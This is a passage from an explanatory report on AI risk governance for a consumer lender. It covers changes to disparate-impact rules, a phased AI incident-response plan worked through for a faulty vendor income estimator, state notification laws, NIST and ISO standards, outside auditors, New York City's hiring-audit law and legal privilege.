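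On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, published a rule eliminating the effects test, effective July 21, 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

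The lender still has good reasons to measure its ratio. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* notes that the law still bans disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the credit act. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law. Someone the lender refuses in December 2026 generally has until December 2031 to sue, and a court may have rejected the CFPB's view by then.

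State law is another risk. RiskTemplate (2026), which sells compliance templates, argues that lenders' exposure under state law is unchanged or, in some states, has grown. The lender's lawyers should check this for each state where it lends. RiskTemplate also says the CFPB's rule ends all disparate impact liability under federal law, which is wrong. The rule covers only the credit act, and people can still bring disparate impact claims under federal employment and housing law.

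The ban on disparate treatment also limits how the lender can fix the problem. The lender can't approve 360 more people because they belong to group B, but it can correct the income estimates of everyone with irregular pay, regardless of group, and then recalculate the ratio.

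## Planning for incidents, choosing standards and using outside experts

Even good tests and monitoring will miss some errors, so Question 5 is whether the organization has a plan for AI incidents. Pointing to an existing plan for data breaches is a weak answer. That plan covers working out what data an intruder took and shutting them out, but an AI incident may not involve an intruder. Even an incorrect prediction can be an AI incident, as an O'Reilly article (2020) points out. The victims may not notice, because an applicant whom a faulty model rejects gets the same letter as any other rejected applicant.

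AI incidents can also be harder to investigate. Microsoft points out that a model may respond differently to the same prompt the next day, so replaying a failure might not reproduce it. Patrick Hall, who co-founded bnh.ai with Andrew Burt, thinks neither the usual security plans nor the usual plans for managing model risk are enough. Hall and Burt argue that security plans can miss attacks that don't involve a break-in, and that banks' methods for managing model risk don't specifically cover security or incident response.

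In a 2025 survey by Pacific AI, which sells AI governance tools, 54% of respondents said their organizations had a plan for AI incidents. The share among all companies may well be lower, because people who answer surveys about AI governance probably work at better-prepared organizations.

### What to do when a model fails

bnh.ai wrote a sample plan and put it online for free. Heires (2020), in *For When Artificial Intelligence Goes Awry*, reported on it that July, and mentioned that bnh.ai and FPF had released the ten questions in June. The plan has six phases, which bnh.ai adapted from cybersecurity.

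Suppose the vendor updates the lender's income estimator without warning, and the new version underestimates irregular pay. The lender finds the error after ten days. By then the loan model has scored this many applications:

60,000 × 10 ÷ 365 ≈ 1,640

The plan opens with *Getting Started* (2020), a page of triage questions for judging legal exposure. Does the event meet the company's own definition of an incident? How quickly must the company respond? Did any third parties follow the company's standards? Does the incident involve sensitive data, or decisions about credit, housing or employment? The lender's incident involves credit, so it should call its lawyers on the first day.

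The first phase is preparation. In *Phase I* (2020), bnh.ai tells companies to define an AI incident, rank incidents by severity, decide who responds, and keep backup copies of models offline. They also need a way to switch a model off, a way for people to appeal its decisions, and a way for staff to override them. IAPP's *AI incident response plans* adds that employees should know who has authority to stop a model.

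If the lender switches off the income estimator, its staff have to ask applicants for pay slips. About 164 applications arrive each day, or nearly 14 for each of its dozen underwriters. That is probably manageable for a week, but the lender should try it for a day before an incident forces it to. The lender can't back up a model that runs on the vendor's computers, so it should ask the vendor to keep the previous version available.

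In the identification phase, the company works out how big the problem is and whether it is a failure or an attack. *Phase II* (2020) lists tests for this, such as comparing recent inputs and predictions with older ones. If the lender's applicants look similar to last month's but their estimated incomes have dropped, the estimator has probably changed.

Containment means limiting the damage. In *Phase III* (2020), bnh.ai tells companies to follow whichever approach they agreed on beforehand, "watch and learn" or "disrupt and disconnect". Watching can make sense when a company wants to understand an attacker's methods. The lender should disconnect the estimator, because it would gain little from watching and every day of delay adds another 164 applications.

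The lender also has to check what else the error affected, because the estimator feeds the credit-limit model too. If the lender recalculates each customer's limit once a month, about 67,000 of its 200,000 customers got a new limit during those ten days, so the credit limits may be a bigger problem than the loan applications.

The eradication phase begins with saving evidence. In *Phase IV* (2020), this evidence includes the input data, software and documentation, along with a record of who handled them. If the vendor restores the old version first, the lender may never be able to show what the faulty one did. A company that can't do without a model can temporarily replace it with fixed rules, human staff or an older model it trusts. It should test the replacement for the same fault.

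Recovery is when the repaired model goes back into use. IAPP recommends measuring its performance first, which the lender could do by comparing the new estimates with pay slips. Finally, in *Phase VI* (2020), bnh.ai tells companies to record what they learned, check their earlier legal analysis against what happened, update the plan and rehearse it. The *AI Incident Response Plan Form* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics is a useful template for the record, with spaces for the vendor and version, the number of people affected, the duration, and why existing controls didn't prevent the incident.

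The structure of bnh.ai's plan has held up well, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) uses similar phases. The bnh.ai plan's list of attacks predates prompt injection, so anyone using it today should add that.

### Finding the affected decisions

The lender normally refuses 43% of applicants, so it would have refused about 700 of the 1,640 even without the error. It now has to identify the people it refused because of the error, and whether it can depends on its earlier answers.

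| Earlier answer | If it was good | If it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory (question 1) | The lender knows that the estimator feeds two models | It corrects the loans and forgets the credit limits |
| Documentation (question 2) | Each decision has a record of the income figure and the estimator's version | It can't tell which decisions used the new version |
| Monitoring (question 7) | A fall in approvals leads staff to the error in ten days | A six-monthly review finds it after up to 30,000 applications |
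| Vendor contract | The vendor gives the date of the change | The lender has to guess when the error began |

The lender can recalculate all 1,640 incomes quickly if it kept the bank transactions and the vendor still has the old version. Otherwise the lender may have to ask for 1,640 sets of pay slips, and some applicants will already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

The lender may also have wrongly told people that it refused them because their income was too low. The rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act excuse some faulty notices that result from an unintentional mechanical, electronic or clerical error. To be excused, the lender must correct the notice as soon as possible and show that it had reasonable procedures for avoiding such errors. A vendor's faulty update may not qualify as such an error, and even if it did, a lender with no inventory or monitoring would struggle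 to show that its procedures were reasonable.

### Whom to tell

bnh.ai's list of people to consider telling includes law enforcement, federal and state regulators, customers, business partners and the operators of AI incident databases. It qualifies these with "if necessary or appropriate", so the lender's lawyers have to work out what the law requires.

Most existing reporting duties cover breaches and outages. Every US state requires companies to tell people about certain data breaches. Nonbank lenders must also tell the FTC within 30 days about a breach affecting at least 500 people. Banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours. The faulty estimator probably triggers none of these duties, because nobody stole data and the lender's systems kept running.

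Starting January 1, 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) places new duties on deployers of automated tools that materially influence decisions about lending, jobs, housing and several other services. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain the tool's role within 30 days. They can then ask for help correcting inaccurate data and for a human review, which the deployer must provide where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must look at the original evidence. An underwriter might meet that standard by checking pay slips, but would not by just rereading the estimator's income figure.

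The lender can use its federal refusal notice for this if the notice also contains what Colorado requires. The lender must keep records for at least three years. The law also requires vendors to tell deployers about important updates "within a reasonable time", which helps the lender, although that could easily be longer than ten days.

California's rules take effect on the same day but cover fewer tools. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), they apply only when a business uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. The business must then offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. California's privacy law also exempts data that the main federal financial privacy law covers, so much of the lender's data may fall outside the rules.

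Colorado's law does not require deployers to report incidents to the state. Laws that require these reports, such as California's SB 53, apply to developers of the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act will require reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, but the EU has postponed its rules for those systems until at least December 2027.

### Choosing a standard

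Question 9 is about published standards, and the checklist gives two examples. Google's recommended practices for responsible AI are general engineering advice, such as using several measures of performance and continuing to monitor a model after release. IEEE 7010-2020, from an engineers' association, describes how to assess a system's effects on human well-being. Neither would help much in deciding who should be in charge of the income estimator or what to do when it fails.

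Two later documents are more useful for that. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary and divides the work into four functions:

- govern: set policies and decide who is responsible;
- map: work out what a system is for and whom it could harm;
- measure: test the system and track its risks;
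- manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and respond to incidents.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, including risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior management. An outside body can certify that an organization meets it, which isn't possible with NIST's framework. But the certificate covers how the organization manages AI rather than the quality of each model, so a certified lender could still have a bad income estimator.

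A good answer to question 9 names the standard, the models the organization applies it to, and the evidence that it did so. "We are aligned with NIST" is too vague to be a good answer.

### Whether a standard protects you in court

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have given a legal defense to some organizations that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. It never took effect, because the state replaced it in May 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law contains no such defense, and complying with it doesn't excuse breaking any other law. It also voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to another company, so the lender's indemnity from its vendor may cover less than it appears to.

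Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI could delay Colorado's new law. The state's detailed rules were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies had too little time to prepare. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw notes that the promise isn't binding.

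A Texas law that took effect on January 1, 2026 provides a defense. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), a defendant is not liable for a violation it discovers through its own internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework. A defendant that discovers the violation through testing, including red teaming, doesn't need to follow a framework to use this defense.

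The Texas law presumes that everyone took reasonable care, though the attorney general can try to prove otherwise. Best Lawyers mistakenly says this presumption depends on complying with NIST's framework or finding violations through testing. But it is right that documentation matters, since the attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, data, known limitations and monitoring.

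The Texas defense would be of little use to the lender. It applies only to cases the attorney general brings under the Texas law, which bans intentional discrimination and doesn't treat a disparate impact as sufficient proof of intent. The lender couldn't use it against an applicant suing under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Following a framework may still help the lender show a court that it was careful, but doing so won't automatically defeat a claim.

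### What outsiders can add

Question 10 is whether the organization uses outside experts. They can supply skills it lacks, such as investigating an attack or measuring bias, and they have less reason to protect a colleague's work. The lender might hire a statistician to test the income estimator on past applicants and a security firm to attack the loan model.

bnh.ai sold this kind of help, and Hall and Burt mention drafting incident plans for customers, but the merit of their advice doesn't seem to depend on who gave it. The FTC, which had nothing to sell, told companies in April 2020 to consider independent expertise, and bnh.ai gave away its own incident plan. That still leaves open how much help to buy. The lender could adapt the free plan itself and save its money for tests its staff can't do.

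The outsider should also be independent. New York City's rules for audits of hiring tools exclude anyone who helped build, sell or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor, or who has a significant financial interest in either. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

### What happened in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little an audit requirement can achieve. Since July 2023, employers using certain automated hiring tools have had to have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

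The other employers may not have been breaking the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or simply has no tool that it covers.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

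Even a published audit may not change much, because the law sets no pass mark. An employer could report an adverse impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so they would not have tested for the age discrimination that Mobley alleged in his case against Workday.

Under laws signed in September 2026, California will set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and ban anyone not on it from doing audits that cover compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

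### When findings stay private

A company may hesitate to hire an expert whose report a plaintiff could later use against it. Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection can help. The privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and can extend to an expert who helps the lawyer give it. Work-product protection covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so the lender can't keep its approval rates secret by sending them to a lawyer.

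Hiring an expert through a law firm doesn't always protect the expert's report from disclosure in a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give a security firm's report on a data breach to customers who were suing it. Capital One's lawyers had directed the work, but the bank had already hired the security firm for similar services and would have needed such a report anyway. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. In 2015 another court let Target withhold most of the documents from an investigation conducted for its lawyers, which Target had kept separate from its ordinary investigation.

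The lender should therefore expect to have to disclose its routine audits in a lawsuit. After the income estimator fails, the lender's lawyers could commission a separate investigation to help them assess possible claims, and share the results with as few people as possible. If the lender later wants to use a favorable finding in court, it will probably have to disclose related unfavorable ones too.

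The rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also protect lenders that test themselves for discrimination and correct what they find. This protection covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending in people posing as applicants. The lender calculated its adverse impact ratio from its own loan files, so a plaintiff could still obtain the ratio.
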